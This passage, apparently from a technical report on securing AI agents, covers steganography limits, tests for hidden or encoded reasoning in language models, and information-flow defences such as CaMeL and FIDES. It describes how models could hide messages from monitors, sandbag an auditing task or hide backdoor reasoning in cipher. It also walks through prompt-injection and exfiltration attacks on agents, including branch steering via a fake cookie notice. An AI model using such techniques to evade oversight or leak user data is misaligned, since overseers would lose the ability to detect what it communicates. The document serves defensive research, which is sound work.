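The proof shows that a warden who could spot the messages could also distinguish the output of a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool, from true randomness. If cryptographers are right that nobody can do this in a feasible time, nobody can spot the messages in that time either. A warden with unlimited time could still succeed by trying every key, so this guarantee is weaker than a relative entropy of zero. It also applies more broadly, to any kind of communication that meets the conditions. Hopper and colleagues count the timing of messages as part of the communication, so the result is not limited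 to words.

They call the sampling assumption the weakest point of all their schemes. A person who drafts the same email ten times remembers the earlier drafts, so the drafts are not independent, and a real warden would exploit this. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich observe that steganography often fails in practice because its designers wrongly assume they can sample covers well. They also show that knowing too little about what came earlier can be catastrophic for the sender.

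Ker adds that this kind of scheme takes a lot of work and that the message would have to be very small, which would hinder the theft of a large archive much more than that of a password.

### The square root law

Most research on steganography concerns photographs, and nobody knows the exact probabilities of real photographs. A sender who hides something in one changes its statistics slightly. Under the square root law, as Ker puts it, the amount a sender can hide securely is asymptotically proportional to the square root of the space available. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the standard example. If one cover can hold y bits at a given risk of detection, a cover four times as large can hold only 2y bits at the same risk.

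The coin example shows why. The relative entropy was 0.029 bits per toss at 60 percent heads, but it is 0.0072 bits at 55 percent, so halving the bias reduces the evidence per toss to about a quarter. A sender with 400 tosses at 55 percent therefore gives away the same total evidence, 2.9 bits, as a sender with 100 tosses at 60 percent. Halving the bias means altering half the share of tosses, but with four times as many tosses the sender still makes twice as many alterations, so the message can be twice as long.

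More generally, if a sender alters m elements out of n, the evidence per element is roughly proportional to (m/n)². The total is n times as much, or

n × (m/n)² = m²/n,

and this stays constant only if m grows in proportion to √n.

In Ker's simplest version of the theorem, if m grows faster than √n, some detector is as accurate as the warden wants once covers are large enough. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. This version assumes that the elements of a cover are independent, but the pixels of a photograph are not. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) ran experiments with three real steganography methods, and Ker reports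 that the detectors of the time behaved as the law predicts.

The law gives an advantage to a warden who watches many messages. If a sender hides a fixed number of bits in every message, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of messages, and Ker notes that the chance of escaping detection falls exponentially. To stay safe, the sender has to hide less and less in each message. The warden gets this advantage only by combining evidence from many messages, and in 2010 Ker knew of no good general way to do that.

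### What each side knows

The square root law assumes that the sender knows the cover imperfectly and the detector knows it perfectly, as Ker made explicit in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010). He found a parallel law for cases where the detector's knowledge is imperfect too. If the sender's knowledge is perfect, the law does not apply, because the sender can leave the cover's statistics unchanged. The length of the safe message then grows in direct proportion to the cover's size.

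*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* overstates the law's scope by describing it as valid for any approach to steganography. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt" because several respectable models allow proportional growth. It traces the disagreement to different views of which steganographic methods are realistic.

Even with photographs, a sender may be able to hide more from existing detectors than the square root law allows. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) discusses earlier experiments in which a sender spread a message over as many as 16,000 images. At a constant risk of detection, the message's size grew roughly with the number of images to the power of 0.85, so a hundred times as many images could hold a message about 50 times as large, compared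 with ten times under the square root law. The researchers who ran the experiments attributed this to the detector hardly reacting to hidden content in a sizable share of the images.

These experiments don't contradict the theorem, because they measured trained neural networks and the theorem is about the best possible detector. A monitoring team can only use detectors that exist. In the experiments, the sender and the warden used the same detector. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that the sender could generally hide less when the two used different detectors, regardless of whose was better. A company that monitors its agents therefore has a good reason to keep its detector private.

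### When a model writes the cover

In 2009, Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build perfectly secure steganography for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side would know the covers perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field's first 25 years, also says that nobody ever knows the underlying statistics of digital media perfectly. That is true of a photograph of a real street, but the statistics of text from a language model can be known perfectly.

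Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who controls this software has the exact probabilities of the model's ordinary output. The software can also draw repeatedly and independently from the same point in the text. The assumption that Hopper and colleagues considered their weakest is therefore realistic for a language model. Schroeder de Witt's note reviews several recent schemes for hiding messages in generated content so that no feasible test would detect them. Their assumptions range from a shared secret key and a good model of the sender's output to little more than sufficiently unpredictable text.

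The table compares the three rates of growth, assuming that one report can safely hold 10 bits.

| Number of reports | Square root law (bits) | Power of 0.85 (bits) | Sender who knows the cover exactly (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 501 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 25,119 | 100,000 |

Under the square root law, a sender needs 164 reports to transmit a 128-bit encryption key, while a sender who knows the cover exactly needs 13. The starting figure of 10 bits is arbitrary, but the gap between the columns widens in the same way for any starting figure, and agents can produce a great deal of text.

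The entropy of the cover limits how much even perfect hiding can conceal. A reply with only one possible wording cannot hide anything in its words, while a long essay can hide a lot. This is also why Hopper and colleagues need letters that are hard to predict.

The sender in these results is whoever controls the choice of tokens, usually not the outsider who plants a hidden instruction. With a hosted model, the provider's software chooses the tokens. The outsider can ask the agent to hide something, but the agent must do so by deciding what to write, without direct access to its own probabilities. Its deliberate choices will probably differ a little from its usual ones. If so, the relative entropy between its altered and usual output is above zero, and a warden who knew the usual output well enough could in principle detect the difference.

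A warden rarely knows an agent's usual output that well, because it depends on the task, the files the agent has read and everything that has happened so far. A monitor may have only one example of what the agent writes in a given situation. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with the reasoning that models write out before they answer. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, a monitor needs examples known to be innocent, but picking these out is the problem it was supposed to solve. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so examples from one model may be of little use for another.

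### What current models can do

Many researchers instead ask a second language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check can miss hidden messages, because text containing one can look entirely normal, and that it can also flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model uses odd wording in its reasoning, and they consider it unclear whether this was harmless or an attempt to encode something.

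Anwar and colleagues described the steganographic abilities of current models as nascent. In the 2025 experiments they cite, models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the content became more complex. Researchers could also elicit hidden communication by training models for it or by training them against an overseer. In a note, Schroeder de Witt reports that these abilities are improving rapidly and mentions preliminary evidence that agents with tools may be able to build secure schemes from public descriptions. That would remove one obstacle, because an agent that can run its own software does not have to rely on its own choice of words to hide a message.

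In October, Loupia (2026) reported a more recent test in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 drew images and hid sentences in them without being told how. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44 of the 50 images that contained a message, although the two models shared no key.

This result is partly reassuring, because the theorems describe messages that stay hidden from everyone without the key, and most of the messages in this test did not. A company could use a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra as its monitor. But the test also shows that a sender and a receiver from different companies can understand each other without arranging anything beforehand, so they might get messages past a weaker monitor. The 88 percent success rate covers only images that contained a message, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms ordinary pictures would cause.

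Monitoring may be getting harder for other reasons. Companies commonly have one advanced agent check another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that make this checking possible are weakening.

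None of this is evidence that agents in everyday use are sending undetectable messages. Researchers who demonstrated data theft from Copilot and other products used images, links and file transfers, which were easier. Anwar and colleagues had to simulate hidden reasoning to study it, because current models were not good enough at it. Still, a monitor that finds nothing does not prove that there are no hidden messages, since it would also find nothing if they were perfectly hidden. Testing how well models can hide messages when asked provides better evidence, but the results go out of date with each new model.

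### Who benefits from a message?

Anwar and colleagues propose a way to look for hidden messages that works even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. People hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help whoever can read it to do something. The test therefore compares how much the text helps a receiver, which may know the code, with how much it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code.

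The auditor gives both readers a task with known answers and measures how well each does with the text and without it. Let I_rec be the receiver's improvement and I_sen the sentinel's. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and dividing it by I_rec gives a normalised gap of

1 − I_sen/I_rec.

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps the receiver and the sentinel equally, and 1 means it helps only the receiver. In one experiment, a model's reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and a sentinel's by 37 points. The gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29, so the sentinel could not use about 29 percent of the helpful information.

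The task in that experiment was to keep track of a series of coin flips. The researchers trained one model to reason normally, one to use two code words and one to use four. When the same model wrote the reasoning, received it and served as the sentinel, the gap was close to zero, as it should be. With the four-word model as receiver, the gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew no code words and 0.29 for one that knew two of the four.

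In a simpler test, the receiver saw a model's reasoning in plain text, and the sentinel saw a copy with some words in a basic cipher. The gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share of ciphered words rose from none to all. A much smaller sentinel produced a negative gap when few words were ciphered, because it was worse at the tasks and benefited more from any help.

In the most realistic test of hiding, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input activates. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with every sentinel they used as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5 did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, possibly because a model from the same family as the one writing the cipher can partly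 decode it. A company choosing a sentinel should therefore not assume that the newest model is best.

The method can also help remove hidden content. Giving the sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, and the researchers confirmed that the sentinel worked out the code words more often. They also trained a model to paraphrase the coded reasoning so that the sentinel could use it and the receiver's answers stayed the same. The paraphrasing almost eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable instead of destroying it.

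Anthropic had already used a different test for encoded reasoning. It had another model paraphrase the reasoning, trained one copy of the underlying model on the original and another on the paraphrase, and compared how well they did. If the copy trained on the original does better, the wording may have contained something hidden. But the test can miss a code based on meaning, which can survive paraphrasing, and a careless paraphrase can lose legitimate steps, making the copies differ even when nothing was hidden. Anwar and colleagues avoid both problems by having the two readers use the same text.

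### Where this test can fail

The auditor has to choose the right task. In one experiment, a cipher changed the words but left the numbers readable. On maths problems the gap stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough for that task. When the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply. An auditor who had tried only the maths problems would have concluded that nothing was hidden. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a range of tasks based on specific threats, but these could still miss leaks that the auditor hasn't thought of. Lampson acknowledged much the same limitation in 1973.

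A signal that any capable model can use doesn't count as steganography under this definition, even if people overlook it. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, applicants with English nationality were always rejected and those with Welsh nationality were always approved. The model learned to write negative summaries for one group and positive ones for the other, without stating their nationality. This brought its accuracy to about 90 percent, compared with 70 percent for a rule based on income and expenses. The sentinel could use the tone at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap. A bank that relied on the gap alone would have missed the bias.

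A model may also deliberately do badly on the auditing task to hide that it can read the message. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than in an ordinary test, because the model would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose ability it may not know. A positive gap can also occur without deliberate hiding if the receiver is better at the task than the sentinel. If the gap persists with several capable sentinels, hiding becomes the more likely explanation.

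The test works only if the auditor can intercept the text and replay it to both readers, observe their responses without real consequences, and see the effect before the test ends. A model's own reasoning usually meets these conditions, because the model that writes it also uses it, and the auditor can run that model again. Two agents owned by the same company could meet them too.

This approach is much less suited to detecting leaks to an outsider. If an agent hides a customer's diagnosis in an email to a stranger, the auditor can give the email to a sentinel but cannot test the stranger, who has the key and will not cooperate. The auditor could use a copy of the agent as a substitute receiver, but this would work only if the copy knows the code, and an agent that encrypts a message with the stranger's public key may be unable to read it afterwards. The stranger may also wait months before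 using the diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt, also a co-author of Anwar's, therefore says the value of this approach depends on whether anyone can observe the effects in time to prevent harm.

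## Can system design close the channels without detection?

A detector has to recognise an attack or a hidden message, and a clever sender can disguise both. Information-flow control instead restricts data based on where it came from and where it is going, whatever it looks like. The system labels data by secrecy and trust, updates the labels as programs combine the data, and blocks any flow that breaks the rules for those labels.

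### Noninterference

The strictest rule a system can enforce is noninterference, which Millen connected to channels with zero capacity. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a machine whose users enter commands and see outputs. Let w be the whole sequence of commands that all users enter, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands of one group, G. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Group G does not interfere with another group if

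out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in the other group.

The rule can also apply to particular commands, such as those for creating, changing and deleting a certain file. If these commands must not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, then the file must always appear to that user not to exist, whatever other people have done since. Even an error message that the file's name is already taken would break the rule.

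Goguen and Meseguer did not assume that information flow is transitive. A policy can let Alice affect Bob and Bob affect Carol while forbidding Alice to affect Carol directly. This lets a system send all outgoing data through one checkpoint, such as an encryption program or a censor.

Strict noninterference is often too strong a requirement. When a login screen rejects a wrong password, it unavoidably reveals that the password is something else. Systems therefore need declassification, the deliberate, limited release of secret data. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives the example of a program that releases Alice's data only after somebody pays her ten dollars.

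### Labels that combine

In 1976, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, showed how to organise labels so that a system can work out which flows to allow. A lattice puts labels in order from less to more restrictive, and data may flow only towards labels that are at least as restrictive. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then

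label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

For secrecy, a label can be the list of people allowed to read something. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read a budget, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a contract, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The join of two labels is the overlap between their lists. For trust, the simplest lattice has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything a program makes partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

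Labels can only become stricter as data combines, unless somebody declassifies the data or vouches for it. This is a serious problem for agents because nobody can trace which parts of a prompt influenced which words of a model's answer, so the safe assumption is that every part influenced every word. After an agent reads one confidential memo and one web page, all its output must be labeled both confidential and untrusted, and the agent can do very little with output labeled that way.

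### Why safe systems block too much

Copying a secret into a public file is an explicit flow. Data can also leak through an implicit flow, in which a program's choices depend on a secret. If a program writes 1 to a public file when the secret is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", anyone who reads the file can learn the secret, even though the program never copied it.

Shmatikov's lecture covers rules for catching both kinds of flow before a program runs. When a program assigns a value to a variable, the variable's label must be at least as strict as the labels of everything used to compute the value. If the assignment happens only under some condition, the variable's label must also be at least as strict as the condition's label. The second rule catches the program that writes 1 or 0. It also rejects a program that writes 1 in either case, even though that program reveals nothing.

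A better checker could recognise that program as harmless, but no checker can classify every program correctly. Leaking a secret is a property of a program's behaviour, just as deleting files is, so Rice's theorem applies too. A checker that never misses a leak must therefore reject some harmless programs.

In practice, the false alarms are a bigger obstacle than the theorem. Goguen and Meseguer complained that flow analysis produces many cases that cannot occur but that someone still has to examine. Geoffrey Smith later surveyed the method's principles and sought to explain why programmers had used it so little.

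### A kernel with a proof

Real software can achieve noninterference. One example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a version of noninterference.

The kernel divides a machine into partitions, each with its own memory and fixed turns on the processor. The proof assumes that every program in every partition is malicious and that they all work together. They still cannot learn what another partition contains, except through connections the policy allows. A partition can hold a full copy of Linux and its applications, so the untrusted software does not have to be small or well written.

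Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a moderately complex system. Murray and colleagues did so for storage channels, within their model of the machine, and found some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. In one case, a program could delete its own reference to an object and find out whether another partition still held one, because the kernel destroys an object when its last reference disappears. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete.

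The proof took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code meets its specification. The later proof would have been far harder without the earlier one.

The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It covers only single-processor machines whose devices cannot write directly to memory or interrupt programs. Connections between partitions must also stay fixed, because changing them would itself send a signal.

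The proof does not cover timing channels. A partition can overrun its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends, and programs can signal through the processor's cache, the fast memory they share. Murray and colleagues list remedies, such as emptying the cache at each switch, but each reduces performance. They argue that nobody can fully rule out timing channels on ordinary modern hardware and that designers can only slow the leaks to a rate that suits the risk.

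A kernel like this could hold an agent in a partition whose only connection leads to a monitor, but the monitor would still have to decide which messages to let through. In *AgenticOS* (June 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proposed an operating system for agents that does part of this job. Before starting, an agent declares the files, websites and recipients its task requires, and the system creates only the abilities needed to reach them. The agent never holds a password or a network connection. Instead, it asks a gateway to fetch a document or send a message, and the gateway pads and paces outgoing traffic to slow covert channels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that permitted abilities can still add up to a leak, for instance when an agent reads an internal system, has a model summarise the contents and writes a report.

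### An email task in CaMeL

In 2023, Willison suggested dividing an agent's work between a privileged language model that plans it and never reads outside material, and a quarantined one that reads this material but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, makes this division strict by having the privileged model write the complete plan before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it to agents that operate a screen.

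Suppose that a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project and wants it sent to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward her latest message to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
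2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in a variable, a named container whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the malicious one, and writes a summary. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
4. The interpreter checks the program's restrictions on access, such as whether the manager may read data from these emails.
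5. If the check succeeds, the interpreter sends the summary.

The quarantined model may follow the malicious instruction, but it cannot send anything. The program has no step for writing to a stranger, and nothing in an email can add one. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity. It holds however the instruction is worded, so the defence does not depend on recognising the attack.

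The attacker can still influence the content of the permitted steps. The email could make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which the manager would then receive. The risk would be greater if the plan took the recipient's address from an email, because the attacker could supply a different address. CaMeL relies on its access restrictions to stop this.

Some requests do not suit a plan written in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the privileged model cannot write the steps without reading the email.

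### A meeting request in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner react to what the agent finds. The planner chooses one step at a time while ordinary software tracks a secrecy label and a trust label for every piece of data. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has already seen, the software hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

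In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The planner fetches the emails, whose contents go into variables. It then has a quarantined model check for a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable. The planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading its contents.

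The planner has now seen untrusted data, but only one bit of it, which is too little to contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can treat a yes or no more leniently than free text. However, an agent that reveals many such answers can still leak confidential data. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000.

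The planner can also choose to open a whole email. After that, the software treats everything the planner decides as untrusted and blocks any consequential action, such as a payment.

For tools that send data out, the policy in Microsoft's later tests allows a message if the decision to send it came from trusted data alone or if every recipient is already allowed to read the contents. The first condition lets users share their own secrets, but it also lets through mistakes an agent makes without an attacker's influence, such as picking the wrong recipient. Hempel and colleagues' monitor requires both conditions, which is safer but blocks more legitimate messages.

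The second condition can fail if a recipient's software passes data on. In the attack on Copilot Cowork, the only recipient was the agent's own user, but Teams still leaked the message's contents. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, although they say a system can check these too.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, and none succeeded against an agent using FIDES with its policy checks.

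The result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers had labelled as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks used. In real use, someone has to assign the labels without knowing where the next attack will come from. The result does show that the software enforces its policy correctly when the labels are right. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and then acting on its contents.

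The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the tasks that the policy checks would otherwise prevent, but the checks still prevent many. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES did only 6.3 percent worse than an ordinary agent when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The policy checks were off in that comparison, so it measures how much the variables reduce the model's performance, not how many tasks the checks prevent. With the checks on, o1 raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

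Some of the failures occur because the policy is working as intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as making a payment. The software can't distinguish a legitimate bill from a forged one, since both are untrusted data that would determine where money goes.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a loss of up to 30 percent of completed tasks for CaMeL and FIDES on this benchmark. They consider the usual comparison unfair because an undefended agent in real use asks a person to approve its consequential actions, and benchmarks do not count these interruptions. A system with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks the policy.

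They therefore counted how often a person would have to step in. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. The ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of the tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planner the policy so that it can plan around it, reached 59.1 percent. This is a good argument for labels, because people stop reading approval requests when they get them constantly.

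Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten. But people can judge only what they see, and a user who vouches for a PDF also vouches for any text in it that does not appear on the page. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their count that people always judge correctly, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

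### What the labels miss

FIDES tracks labels on data as it moves, so it catches explicit flows but not implicit ones. For example, if an agent reads a confidential file and the contents determine which of two websites it visits, each visit may be permitted, but the owner of the sites learns something about the file from the choice. The attack on Anthropic's web-fetch tool worked in much the same way.

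Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference, which would close this channel, but rejected it as too restrictive. An agent that had read anything confidential would essentially have to stop using any tool whose effects an outsider might see. They instead chose a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which earlier systems for phones and browsers also used. They also exclude timing and network packet size, so the system would not stop the eavesdropper McDonald and Bar Or studied.

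A plan written in advance limits implicit flows but does not remove them. If a plan has b yes-or-no branches and no loops, it has at most 2ᵇ possible paths, so someone who sees which path the agent takes learns at most b bits. The CaMeL plans that Foerster and colleagues measured on AgentDojo had 3.7 branches on average. A leak of about four bits is small enough for most purposes, though it can reveal a very short secret. Loops raise the limit because an observer could count how many times the agent repeats a step.

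### Labels on web pages and screenshots

These designs depend on knowing where each piece of data came from, which a web page sometimes shows. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab. The agent received each page as a structured list of its elements instead of a picture. The researchers labelled everything users had written as untrusted and the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted, and the software replaced the untrusted text with variables. No attack succeeded, and the agent never needed a person's approval. In every test, it completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent, because the hidden instructions no longer diverted it from them.

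However, the tasks were unusually easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what anyone had written. An agent asked to find the most helpful reply in a discussion would have to read untrusted text.

A screenshot has no labels to separate the user's own mail from an advertisement beside it, so to be safe the software must treat the whole picture as untrusted. A planner that looks at the screen even once can then no longer do anything consequential. But an agent that works through a screen normally looks before every step, because it needs to see where a button is to click it.

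The actions are also harder to check. A policy can check the recipient field of an email tool, but a click has only a position on the screen. Depending on what is there, the click may log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the data policies that CaMeL and FIDES normally enforce and kept only the fixed plan.

### Planning without seeing the screen

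Researchers found that a model can often predict what a screen will show well enough to plan for it. In their design, the privileged model writes a plan that covers many possible situations. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second model answers yes or no to whether the description matches something the plan anticipated, such as a login page. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. If the plan calls for a click, the interpreter uses the position that the vision model found.

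Such plans are much longer than those for email, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. The extra branches raise the limit on what the agent's path can reveal to about 40 bits, roughly the information in an eight-letter password. Reaching that limit would require every branch to depend on the secret and an outsider to see every result.

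Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance and raises that of a small open model by up to 19 percent. Both figures count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The next table separates single attempts from repeated ones and leaves out 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot score, which it counts as successes by default.

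| Agent and tasks | No defence | Fixed plan, one attempt | Fixed plan, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 339 tasks | 60 solved (17.7%) | 51 solved (15.0%) | 77 solved in 3 attempts (22.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 tasks it solved undefended | 109 solved | 31 solved (28.4%) | 62 solved in 5 attempts (56.9%) |

On a single attempt, the small model did slightly worse with the defence, and Claude kept little more than a quarter of its successes. Repeated attempts help only if the successful one can be identified, and an agent that tries five times to pay a bill may pay it more than once. The defence may reduce the best agents' performance even more than these results suggest, because the researchers limited the undefended Claude to 15 steps per task. With that limit, it solved 37.7 percent of OSWorld, compared with a published 58.1 percent with 50 steps.

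The loss in task success may shrink as models improve, because success depended mostly on the model that wrote the plan. When three very different agents carried out the plans on the same 60 tasks, they all solved between 65 and 68 percent within five attempts. The fixed plan also used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a FIDES-style planner that chose one step at a time used 29.6 times as many for similar results.

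Separating the models also helps privacy. A company could run the vision model on its own computers and use an outside provider only for planning. The provider would then see the user's request but not the screen, which would reduce leakage to model providers, a problem Hempel and colleagues left out of their design.

### Steering a fixed plan

An attacker who cannot add steps to an agent's plan may still be able to choose which of the existing steps it follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Plans for using the web usually include a step for dismissing cookie notices, because so many sites have them. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The vision model identified the ad as a cookie notice, so the interpreter followed the plan as written and clicked to dismiss it, which took the agent to a site the attacker had chosen.

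One defence, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, stopped the attack in one kind of advertisement but not in another. A second, having an independent model check the result, did not reliably distinguish false notices from real ones unless it also blocked many legitimate clicks. In a separate attack, tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels got past the independent model even when it was set to be very strict.

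Detection is therefore still needed, but for a narrower purpose. The attacker must now find a harmful path within a plan that the user's request produced. This is easy for a routine step such as closing a notice and much harder for a bank transfer, where the attacker would have to mislead the vision model several times in ways that fit the plan. A person could also read the plan before it runs, which is impossible with an agent that decides each step as it goes. But the plans in these tests averaged over 200 lines, which is a lot to read for a task as small as changing a font size.

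### Leaving out one ingredient

Labeling every piece of data takes a lot of work, and most products do not do it. Willison's warning about private data, untrusted content and outside communication leads to a simpler rule that no agent should have all three. In effect, the rule labels the whole agent instead of each piece of data.

Some products make the rule hard to follow. Willison (2025), in *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which had all three ingredients because it could read a user's private projects, read strangers' comments on public ones, and publish changes. Researchers placed a request in a public comment, and when the user asked an agent to look at the comments, it published the names of the user's private projects. After a similar demonstration against Atlassian's connector, Willison recommended that a person confirm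 any reply an attacker could see before the agent posts it.

In October 2025, Meta published a similar rule called the Agents Rule of Two. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data, such as an injected instruction to delete files.

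Both rules make agents much less useful. An assistant that answers email reads messages from strangers, can see private correspondence and sends replies, so it cannot do its job without breaking the rule. Dividing the work into sessions helps with some tasks. One session can research a subject on the web without access to private data, and another can use the findings without being able to send anything out. The findings may still contain hidden instructions, so the second session must also be unable to do serious damage.

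OpenAI applied the rule to outgoing traffic when it gave its Codex coding agent internet access in June 2025. It left access off by default and let users restrict it to approved sites. The standard list contained 71 sites that programmers commonly download software from, and Willison pointed out that any of them might offer a way to send data out. Users could also limit the agent to requests that fetch data, which helps, but the address of such a request can still contain a secret.

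Asking for approval has similar gaps. Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, tended to ask before submitting a form. A researcher got around this with a page that transmitted text as the agent typed it, and obtained the user's private email address. OpenAI now advises developers to treat typing into a form as transmission, which covers this case.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further in the same direction by limiting outgoing requests, so it does not need to recognise an injected instruction. Check Point found an exit that the limits did not cover, a pop-up window. A proof like seL4's could in principle rule out such a gap, but that proof took years for fewer than 9,000 lines of code, and a modern web browser has millions.

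## What capacity remains after outputs are cleaned and rate-limited?

Information-flow control limits which messages an agent may send, but a permitted message can still carry hidden data in its wording, layout or timing. A monitor acting as an active warden can counter this without finding the hidden data. It rewrites every outgoing message to remove variations that make no difference to an honest reader, then limits how much the agent can send in a given time.

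Cleaning works because hidden data has to be encoded in some choice the sender makes. Suppose a report has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well. Those choices can carry 20 bits. If the monitor rewrites the report so that it always uses the same word from each pair, every version comes out identical, and none of the 20 bits survive. The monitor does not need to know what code the agent used, or whether it used one, so cleaning destroys even messages that no test could detect.

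### One exit for text

Metere built an egress monitor on this principle. He assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and knows how the defence works, but does not control the monitor or its host computer.

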